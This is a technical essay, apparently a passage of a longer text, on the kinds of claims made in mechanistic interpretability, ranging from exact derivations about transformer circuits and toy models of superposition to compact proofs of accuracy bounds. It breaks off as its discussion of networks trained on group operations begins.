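# Derived results and conjectures in mechanistic interpretability

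## Kinds of claim and kinds of support

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode. It identifies the parts inside the network that produce those outputs, whereas other approaches to interpretability may only relate inputs to outputs. A typical finding, such as "this head copies the previous token", can express several different claims, which need different support.

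### Basic concepts

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Running the network on an input produces intermediate numbers, called activations, at each layer before the output. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Gradient descent computes which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Since no one writes the resulting algorithm, researchers have to work out what it is.

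Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, often adds a second vector encoding the token's position, and passes the result through layers that each add something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. To "attend" to a position means to put weight on it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates this operation into two products of weight matrices, the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the weight goes, and the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines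 what the head adds.

The same work described induction heads. In a text of the form "a b … a", an induction head at the second "a" attends to "b" and raises the probability that "b" comes next. It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes information about each token into the next position. The position of "b" then contains information about "a", which the induction head can match to the second "a".

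A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, hoping that the listed directions are the features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means replacing an internal activation with another value and recording how the output changes. Ablation is patching that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting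 it to zero.

### Four questions about any claim

Claims differ in what they are about. A claim about an architecture holds for every setting of the weights. A claim about one trained network may fail for an otherwise identical network trained from a different random initialization. A claim about the training process concerns which networks training produces.

Claims differ in which inputs or training runs they cover. One may hold for every sequence of up to 256 tokens, and another for English prose on average. Papers often report a finding without stating its scope.

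The support for a claim may be a proof, an exhaustive check, an experiment on samples, a numerical estimate or a plausible story. Experiments also differ in what they show. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding a variable from a network's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

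*What does it assume?* Proofs have premises, and experiments have conditions under which the measured effect means what the experimenter takes it to mean.

A *derived result* follows by proof or exact calculation from stated premises. If nobody has shown that a network satisfies those premises, the result is a *conditional theorem* for that network. A *verified claim* is a statement about a particular trained network that somebody has checked, either by a sound computation, which settles every case covered, or by experiment, which settles only the cases tried. A *heuristic argument* relies on at least one unproved assumption, such as that two quantities are independent or that training has converged. A *conjecture* is a precise statement put forward as true without proof.

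### One sentence, five claims

Here is "this head copies the previous token" in five versions.

| Version | About | Covers | Support | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the weights | a matrix written by hand | every position | exact calculation | perpendicular embeddings |
| Bound on attention | one trained head | every input up to a fixed length | exhaustive check of scores | each score depends on two tokens only |
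| Average attention | one trained head | texts like the sample | measurement | a representative sample |
| Effect of ablation | one trained network | the inputs tried | experiment | a known response from the other parts |
| Prediction about training | the training process | runs that meet the premises | proof, or a plausible story | a simplified setup |

For the identity, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down a matrix that makes a first-layer head favour the previous token. With $p_t$ for the vector that encodes position $t$, and $T$ for the length of the sequence, it is

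$$W=\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top}.$$

The head's score between positions $t$ and $s$ is $x_t^{\top}Wx_s$, where $x_t$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ plus that position's vector. The derived result is that if all the embeddings and position vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the score is exactly 1 when $s=t-1$ and 0 otherwise.

The exact identity does not establish that attention concentrates on the previous token. The softmax spreads the attention at position $t$ over $t$ places, so the previous token receives $e/(e+t-1)$ of it, which is about 1% at position 256. Multiplying $W$ by a factor $\beta$ changes the share to $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+t-1)$, and $\beta$ has to be a little over 10 before the share at that position reaches 99%. Bietti and colleagues mention that rescaling sharpens the attention. The identity also assumes that the vectors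 are mutually perpendicular. Their standard experiment uses vectors of 128 dimensions and sequences of 256 tokens, but 128 dimensions have room for only 128 mutually perpendicular vectors. They rely on random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular, so for their trained networks the identity is a conditional theorem whose premise holds only roughly.

The paper's recall probe compares the trained matrix with the ideal one. It counts how often, across positions $s$, the vector $p_{s+1}$ scores highest with $p_s$ among all the position vectors. This is an exact computation on trained weights, but it measures only rankings. The unscaled matrix above would get a perfect score even though 99% of the attention at position 256 would go to positions other than the previous one. The probe also showed that training stored the right associations much faster for positions below 64 than for later ones,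 so for part of the training run the head was a previous-token head only near the start of a text.

A bound over all inputs would state that, for every sequence and every position, the trained head puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the previous token. Testing every sequence is infeasible because the 65 characters and length 256 of that experiment allow roughly $10^{464}$ of them. But in a first-layer head without normalisation, each score depends on just two tokens and their positions, so a computer need only check about 139 million scores. If the previous position's score exceeds every competing score by at least $m$, whatever the tokens, its share of the attention at position $t$ is at least $1/(1+(t-1)e^{-m})$ on every sequence. The bound would then be a claim verified by a sound computation. Heads in later layers receive vectors that depend on the whole text so far, so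 their scores can't be enumerated this way. Compact proofs, which bound a network's performance with less work than checking every input, are an attempt to handle such cases.

Even this bound covers only where the attention goes. "Copies" is also a claim about what the head writes, and it is harder to pin down than it looks. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the matrix that takes an attended token to its effect on the output scores. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens raise their own probability. They called this strong evidence of copying and warned that it is no proof. A two-token example shows why:

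$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

Researchers usually have only an average, or just an impression of one. Elhage and colleagues described a first-layer head in their two-layer model as attending "primarily" to the previous token, and less to the present token and the one two back. They showed the model's attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but cautioned that a single text, especially a famous one, cannot give much confidence about how heads behave in general. For the induction heads, they used a harder test, random tokens repeated three times. Averages can also hide failures. A head whose attention to the previous token averages 0.99 could ignore that token completely at one position in a hundred, and in the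 half-trained network of Bietti and colleagues, a sample of short texts would have missed the late positions. A bound over all inputs, however, also limits the average on any sample of them.

It is hard to say what would refute a claim that uses the word "primarily" without giving a number. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) criticizes claims such as "this head is an induction head" for the same reason, and asks researchers to set numerical thresholds before the analysis. That seems right to me as a rule for experiments, though a threshold only makes the claim more precise.

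 It does nothing to widen the set of inputs on which anyone has tested it.

Suppose a researcher ablates the head and the model gets worse at continuing repeated sequences. This shows that the head is causally relevant to that behaviour on those inputs, but it doesn't establish the head's causal role, a distinction Hu and colleagues draw. Ablating a head that supplied only a constant vector, which later layers needed to work properly, could produce the same drop. The absence of a drop is ambiguous too, because later components can partly compensate for a missing head, by amounts that vary from input to input. Ablating a head with a perfect attention bound might therefore have almost no effect. Inferring a mechanism from the effect requires identification assumptions, which are conditions under which only one causal explanation fits. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making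 causal claims should have to state these assumptions.

The prediction about training is a different kind of claim because it concerns heads that may not exist yet. Bietti and colleagues give an informal theorem that, in a simplified setup, three gradient steps can produce an induction head, with the last step updating the matrix that picks out the previous token. Each step updates one matrix using the loss over unlimited data, while the embeddings and several other matrices stay frozen at random values. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) contains a related result for two steps, which uses smaller learning rates for longer sequences and holds as the sequence length goes to infinity. Both results are conditional theorems when applied to a language model trained in the ordinary way, on finite data and with all its weights updated at once.

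One can also argue heuristically, without a theorem, that training will produce a previous-token head, because copying the previous token makes induction possible, induction lowers the loss, and gradient descent lowers the loss. One gap in this argument is that some models with position embeddings can build induction heads in a second way, as Elhage and colleagues note. Finding a previous-token head in one model does not show that training produces one in general, and a theorem about training would not identify which head in a given model to examine.

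### What the field needs to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it produces, which must meet four conditions. They must be model-level, meaning they explain the network itself and not the software around it that samples text or calls tools. They must be ontic, meaning they refer to things really present in the network, which a useful rule of thumb need not do. They must be causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace step by step, without gaps, how the output comes about, and they must be falsifiable.

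On this definition, the claim that a head exists because copying is useful would not qualify by itself, since it explains by function. Predicting the right outputs is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that behavioural faithfulness and ask for explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the network's activations at each layer, over some distribution of inputs. They accept that how close the match must be depends on the purpose and the chosen measure of precision. A safety guarantee might need a bound that holds over all inputs, while the average could be enough for someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

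They regard interpretability as a natural science with an unusual subject. Researchers know the weights exactly and can repeat every experiment, yet they proceed mostly by observation and refutation, with theorems in a minor role. Even with better experiments, such a science could fail if networks compute with concepts no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class"; in its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and argue that the field needs at least the weak form to be true.

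They acknowledge that they offer no arguments that it is true. They also don't define an explanatory complexity class or say how to measure "most", and they list making both precise as work to be done before anyone tries to prove it. Until then, it is not a conjecture in the strict sense, because nobody could say exactly what would count as a counterexample.

The case for its necessity is good if the goal is to explain whole networks to people, but weaker for single results. A finding about one previous-token head requires only that head to be intelligible. The enumeration of 139 million scores would bound the head's attention even if the rest of the network used concepts people couldn't understand.

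## What can be derived from an architecture or a toy model

Some statements about a transformer hold whatever its weights are. Elhage and colleagues derived the best known of them by multiplying out the equations of a model with one layer of attention heads and no other layers.

### Expanding a one-layer transformer

Let $e_t$ be the vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $t$ and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into the vector $W_Ee_t$. Each head $h$ adds in the vectors it attends to, multiplied by its output-value matrix $W_{OV}^h$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the total into a score for every token that could come next. With $A^h_{ts}$ for the attention that head $h$ at position $t$ puts on position $s$, the scores are

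$$\ell_t=W_U\Big(W_Ee_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{ts}W_{OV}^hW_Ee_s\Big).$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\ell_t=W_UW_E\,e_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{ts}\,\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big)\,e_s.$$

The first term, the direct path, depends only on the present token, so it can express only which tokens tend to follow which. Each head contributes one more term. Its full OV matrix, $M^h=W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the entry in row $c$ and column $a$ is how much full attention to token $a$ changes the score of token $c$. The softmax converts the entries of the full QK matrix, $W_E^{\top}W_{QK}^hW_E$, into the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$.

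This is a derived result, and its only step is distributing matrix multiplication over addition. It doesn't depend on the data, the loss or the training, so it also holds for a network with random weights. The expansion leaves the attention weights as they are and rearranges only what multiplies them, so the nonlinearity of the softmax doesn't affect it. The result does assume a simplified architecture. Elhage and colleagues left out biases, which can be folded into the weights, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by a factor that depends on the input. They also left out MLP layers, whose neurons act on each position separately. This omission limits the result most, because the terms can't be multiplied out through a neuron's activation function, and MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

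One can look for consequences of the expansion in a trained model. Suppose attention to "keep" lets a head raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Attention weights are positive, so the sign of the effect depends only on the OV entry for "keep" and the output token. Both entries must therefore be positive, so attention to "keep" also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and found them often. The derivation applies only to a single head. The direct path or another head can lower the unwanted scores, so the whole network need not make these errors.

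Each added layer multiplies the number of terms in the expansion. Two attention layers of 12 heads each give 13 × 13 = 169 terms, and 96 such layers, as many as GPT-3 has, would give about $10^{107}$, even without MLPs. The expansion stays exact, but which terms matter depends on the weights. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues ablated the terms that pass through the OV matrices of two heads in succession and found that this made little difference to the loss.

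A later correction to the paper affected this empirical part but not the identity. The software that measured how strongly heads feed into one another had reordered a product of matrices, which is harmless when computing eigenvalues but gave the wrong norm. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The simplified model's outputs stay exactly the same if one rotates the residual stream (the space of vectors that the layers read from and add to) and adjusts every matrix to match. The architecture therefore favours no coordinate axes in that space, though training still might, because the Adam optimiser scales the step for each weight separately.

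### Reading eigenvalues as copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a full OV matrix $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarised it by its eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Mv=\lambda v$ for some mixture of tokens $v$. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying, which agreed with what they found by inspecting the entries.

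The eigenvalues are exact, but calling the head a copying head is an interpretation. It failed for one token in the earlier two-token matrix, and it can fail for most of the vocabulary:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&2\\4&-1&-6\\-4&3&8\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3. Attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the second token's by 4. Attending to the second lowers its own score by 1 and raises the third's by 3. Only the third token raises itself.

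Positive eigenvalues do guarantee that tokens raise their own scores on average, because a matrix's eigenvalues and its diagonal entries have the same sum, here 6. Elhage and colleagues accordingly speak of "copying on average", but a single token can account for the entire average. If OV matrices were symmetric, positive eigenvalues would rule out negative diagonal entries, but nothing in the architecture makes them symmetric.

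Copying can also be judged from the diagonal entries instead of the eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues report that the diagonal leans strongly positive. But a positive entry doesn't guarantee copying, because a head that raises a token's own score by 1 and every other score by 3 makes that token less probable. A stricter test counts how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. All of these can be calculated exactly from the weights, but it is hard to decide which one should define "copying". In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues also saw heads that copy gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens. The paper keeps the eigenvalue statistic as a working definition.

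### The toy model of superposition

The path expansion works with tokens, which anyone can list. Features are harder, since a real network comes with no list of them to check against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by generating data from features they had chosen themselves. Each input $x$ has $n$ features. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a smaller number $m$ of activations, $h=Wx$, and tries to reconstruct it:

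$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),\qquad L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. If the network represents more than $m$ features, their directions can't all be perpendicular, and the features are in superposition.

Part of the paper is calculation. Without the ReLU, and with normally distributed inputs, the loss takes the form

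$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second penalises every overlap between them. One can prove from this that a linear network cannot lower its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, when a single feature $i$ is active and the biases are zero, any negative overlap $W_j\cdot W_i$ produces a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss. Two features that point in opposite directions therefore interfere only when both are active at once, which is rare if features are sparse.

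The smallest case has two features and one activation. Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and $r$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues compared three natural choices of weights. With the biases set to zero, the expected losses are:

| Weights $W$ | What the network does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $[1,0]$ | keeps only the first feature | $rp/3$ |
| $[0,1]$ | keeps only the second | $p/3$ |
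| $[1,-1]$ | stores both in opposite directions | $p^2(1+r)/6$ |

When the second feature is the less important one, superposition has the lowest loss if $p<2r/(1+r)$. For $r=0.1$, each feature must be active less than about 18% of the time. At the boundary, the best of the three choices switches abruptly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this a "phase change", and the networks they trained showed a similar one.

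These formulas are exact, but they compare only three candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the zero-bias case for all weights and found another regime, in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt2$ and the network barely distinguishes the two features. For equally important features, superposition is the best of the three candidates for every $p$ below 1, but the loss in McGrath's regime, $p/3-p^2/4$, is lower than superposition's $p^2/3$ once $p$ exceeds $4/7$.

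McGrath also found loss surfaces with two minima, where gradient descent can reach the better one only from a much smaller region of starting points. So even if we calculate the best weights correctly, a training run may not find them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting in the two-feature experiment and discarded the worst. In another experiment, they trained 1,000 per setting and showed the best.

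*Toy Models of Superposition* gets its richer findings from training alone. With 20 features, five activations and dense data, the network kept only the five most important features. As the features were made sparser, it began to store the less important ones in opposite pairs, and later stored all of them in superposition. With 400 equally important features and 30 activations, the directions settled into pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. These shapes can be partly derived: if the represented features all have length one, the biases are zero and one feature is active at its full value, minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere. The paper offers only a guess about why solutions familiar from three dimensions appear in a space of 30. In a variant with 100 features and 40 neurons, trained networks computed absolute values while their features were in superposition.

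### Why superposition in real networks is still a hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues conjecture that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", but they say it is very unclear which results from the toy model carry over. They expect real networks to show superposition and a mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several, but are much less sure about the geometry. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replicated several of the experiments and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so even the boundaries between regimes may not carry over.

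The usual evidence for superposition in real networks is that many neurons respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the perpendicular directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, both neurons respond to both features even though nothing is in superposition. Bereska and Gavves list this possibility and another, in which noise during training, for instance from randomly switching neurons off, spreads each feature over several neurons.

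A space of $m$ dimensions provably has room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in it can grow exponentially with $m$. But this does not guarantee that the features can be recovered. Elhage, Hume and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. It suggests that for $n$ features, each active with probability $p$, $m$ must grow at least in proportion to $np\ln(1/p)$. At a fixed sparsity, the number of recoverable features would then grow only linearly with $m$. They caution that the bound's link to their toy model is not entirely straightforward.

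A more basic obstacle is that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. The paper's working definition, which it describes as slightly circular, is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Without an agreed definition, they can't count features and compare the count with the number of neurons. So for real networks, the hypothesis isn't yet precise enough to be a conjecture in the strict sense.

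In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study weights that reflect the overlap between features. They now think these weights are a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general. If they are right, superposition also makes it less reliable to read a circuit off the largest entries of a weight matrix, since some of those entries may be by-products of the overlap.

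### Deriving linear representations

Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, that features correspond to directions. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue heuristically for the hypothesis on the grounds that networks consist mostly of linear maps and that a later neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction. They also say that non-linear representations are possible, though probably inefficient, and that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

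*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with theorems. In its model, a text fixes the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token determines the values of all of them. The network assigns the text a vector $f(d)$, where $d$ records which concepts are fixed and their values, and the token a vector $g(c)$, where $c$ lists the values of all the concepts. The next-token probabilities are the softmax of the products $f(d)\cdot g(c)$. For a given concept, let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in that concept. The concept has a linear representation if all the $\Delta_c$ point in the same direction.

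Their first theorem assumes that, whenever the text leaves the concept open, the trained network gives it the same log-odds $k$, whatever the text and whatever the other concepts. The proof idea is short. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves $f(d)\cdot\Delta_c=k$ for every $c$. For any two differences it follows that

$$f(d)\cdot(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'})=0,$$

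so they have the same component in the space spanned by those text vectors. Outside that space the theorem imposes nothing. And if the concept is present exactly half the time, $k$ is zero and the shared component is the zero vector, so the theorem supplies no direction at all.

Constant log-odds hold when all the concepts are independent, which is a strong assumption about language. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, based on gradient descent. They consider a part of the training problem with only two texts, one that fixes the concept as present and one that fixes it as absent, and hold the vectors of both texts constant. Every $\Delta_c$ then has to separate the same two points under an exponential loss. Gradient descent on such a problem is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin, which is the same for every $\Delta_c$ because the two points are the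 same. In a further theorem, they show that when the text vectors are trained as well, their difference also aligns with the $\Delta_c$.

The assumptions behind these results are:

- Concepts are binary, and a text affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes.
- Different combinations of concepts go to different tokens. If every combination has a token, as the main results assume, a vocabulary of 50,000 has room for only 15 concepts.
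- Training covers every combination of concepts and every kind of text.
- Each text has a freely adjustable vector, as if from a lookup table. A transformer has to compute it with weights that all texts share.
- Either the log-odds match as described, or gradient descent optimises the isolated subproblem with a suitable step size.
- When text vectors train too, they and all the $\Delta_c$ start out perpendicular and equally long.

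For fixed text vectors, the theorem requires only that the two differ, which is not quite enough. If one is twice the other, no $\Delta_c$ can have a positive product with the first and a negative product with the second. The loss then has a finite minimum, the part of each $\Delta_c$ perpendicular to the text vectors never changes, and the differences need not align. Randomly drawn vectors are almost never parallel, so excluding this case barely narrows the theorem.

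In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines between the $\Delta_c$ of 0.97 or more, where 1 means perfectly parallel. The theorems do not cover these simulations. With seven concepts, the last assumption requires 66 mutually perpendicular vectors, but the simulated network had seven dimensions, which allow at most seven. The conclusion evidently still holds when that assumption fails, but the proof does not explain why.

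They also tested LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. They took the average difference between the vectors of the same sentences in French and Spanish, and compared it with token differences for 27 concepts. This average aligned better with the related concepts than with the others, though far less closely than in the simulations. The result fits the prediction, but the experiment doesn't test any of the theory's premises, and another cause of linearity could produce the same alignment. Jiang and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result when they say that it strongly validates the theory.

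The theorems also cover only the vectors at the end of the network, where it scores the next token. They do not derive the hypothesis for the middle layers, where many of the features that interpretability researchers look for lie. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) analyzes a related problem, also at the end of the network, of which solution training selects for a linear decoder when many reach the lowest possible loss.

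### Universality

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Some evidence supports it, such as the curve-detecting neurons that recur across vision models. The path expansion can't add to that evidence, because it holds for any weights and so can't show which ones training tends to find.

In the toy model, rotating the activations replaces $W$ with $OW$, where $O$ is the rotation, and leaves $W^{\top}W$ and every output unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different activations, so a sensible version of the universality hypothesis has to ignore such rotations. Even that version would be false as a claim about every training run, because where McGrath's loss surfaces have two minima, two runs on the same data can end in arrangements that no rotation connects. To test a claim about most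 runs, researchers would need a way to decide when two circuits count as the same, and they would have to compare many trained networks. This is easiest where they can write down the candidate algorithms beforehand, as they can for networks trained on group operations.

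## Proving bounds on a trained network

When a task is small enough to list every input with its correct answer, running a network on the whole list measures its accuracy exactly. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing the algorithm inside a network lets us guarantee its accuracy with less work. Such a guarantee is called a compact proof.

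### Bounds that hold even if the explanation is false

A compact proof relies on a program called a verifier. In the notation of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, the verifier $V$ takes the weights $\theta$, the task $G$ and an explanation $\pi$ written out as a string, and returns a number. If $\alpha_G(\theta)$ is the network's true accuracy, the verifier must satisfy

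$$V(\theta,G,\pi)\le\alpha_G(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }\pi.$$

This condition is called soundness, and it must hold for false explanations as well as true ones. Without it, the verifier could copy a claimed accuracy of 100% from the string and return it as the bound. A sound verifier has to check anything it uses from the string against the weights. A false explanation can therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but it can't raise the bound above the true accuracy.

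Two verifiers need no explanation of how the network works. One returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy for every network. This bound is always valid and requires no computation, but researchers call it vacuous because it gives no information about the network. The other verifier uses brute force, running the network on every input and returning the exact accuracy. Compact proofs lie between these extremes and trade off the length of the proof against the tightness of the bound.

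The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network with the given architecture, and the second is a record of running the program on one set of weights. The general argument is a derived result, and the run turns it into a verified claim about one network. Since the record is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues estimate the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run. They measure tightness as the certified accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

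Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds because they must assume that each component they leave unexplained takes the value that most reduces the model's performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

### The largest of four numbers

Their test case was Max-of-K, in which a network reads $K$ numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, $K$ was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which makes about 16.8 million possible sequences. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

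In these networks, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The copying fails to favour the right number only for numbers below about 7. This has little effect because only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. The direct path also contributes little.

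Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Here are seven of the results:

| Strategy | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
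| Low-rank direct path, with a cruder bound on the remainder | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |
| Quadratic attention scores and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on attention forming a weighted average. Take the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20. Its simpler versions have the same largest number and the same last number, and at most one other value drawn from the original, such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The verifier therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 262,144, and it assumes the worst-case order for each. The guaranteed accuracy is lower because the verifier doesn't count a sequence as correct if any of its simpler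 versions fails.

The cubic proof requires little knowledge of what the weights do. A subcubic proof can't list even the three-number combinations, so it relies on the account of how the network works. Since the head pays little attention to numbers far below the largest, the verifier can treat them all together and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

The averaging trick in the table tightens bounds that are loose for a common reason, which is that the verifier minimises related quantities separately. Suppose two quantities depend on $y$. When $y=1$ the first is 0 and the second is 10, and when $y=2$ the first is 10 and the second is 0. Their sum is always 10, but a verifier that minimises each separately gets a lower bound of 0, because the two minima occur at different values of $y$. If it first subtracts the second quantity's average at each $y$ from the second quantity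 and adds it to the first, it gets a bound of 10. Gross and colleagues could use this trick because they knew which parts of the network barely vary with which input. On their networks, it doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Even so, worst-case assumptions can make a proof fail when the correct answer leads by only a small margin. Given 50 and three 49s, the head puts only about 53% of its attention on the 50. With average figures for the copying, the correct answer then leads by about 1.5. Typical entries in the direct path are about 2.5 in size, so a proof that assumes their worst values may fail to certify this sequence, even if the network answers it correctly.

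Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding. They measure understanding by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. The count falls from about $2^{30}$ for brute force to $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof, and to between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ for the subcubic ones. They call the correlation suggestive, which seems fair, since nearly all of the drop occurs between brute force and the cubic proof. Among the subcubic proofs, neither the count nor the number of operations changes much, although some of the strategies would scale better to larger networks.

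The evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound is also moderate. Some strategies approximate the attention scores by a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Certified accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose real matrix was closer to rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how close the matrix was to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in certified accuracy between networks.

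The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole product with a rank-one matrix leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy trivial.

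Small errors can compound quickly. Suppose a calculation multiplies 20 factors, each 10% too high or 10% too low. If all of them are too high, the product is 6.7 times its proper value. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 47%. A proof can't assume independence without showing it, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Research Center, which funded the study, considers proof too strict a standard.

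### A dispute over group operations

Max-of-K networks were easy to interpret. Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks whose workings researchers disagreed about. The networks had learned the operation of a group, mostly $S_5$, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Carrying out one rearrangement after another always amounts to a third, and the network has to name it. With $x$ and $y$ for the two inputs and $z$ for a possible answer, a network with $m$ neurons gives $z$ the score

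$$f(z\mid x,y)=w_b(z)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_u^i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x)+w_r^i(y)\big].$$

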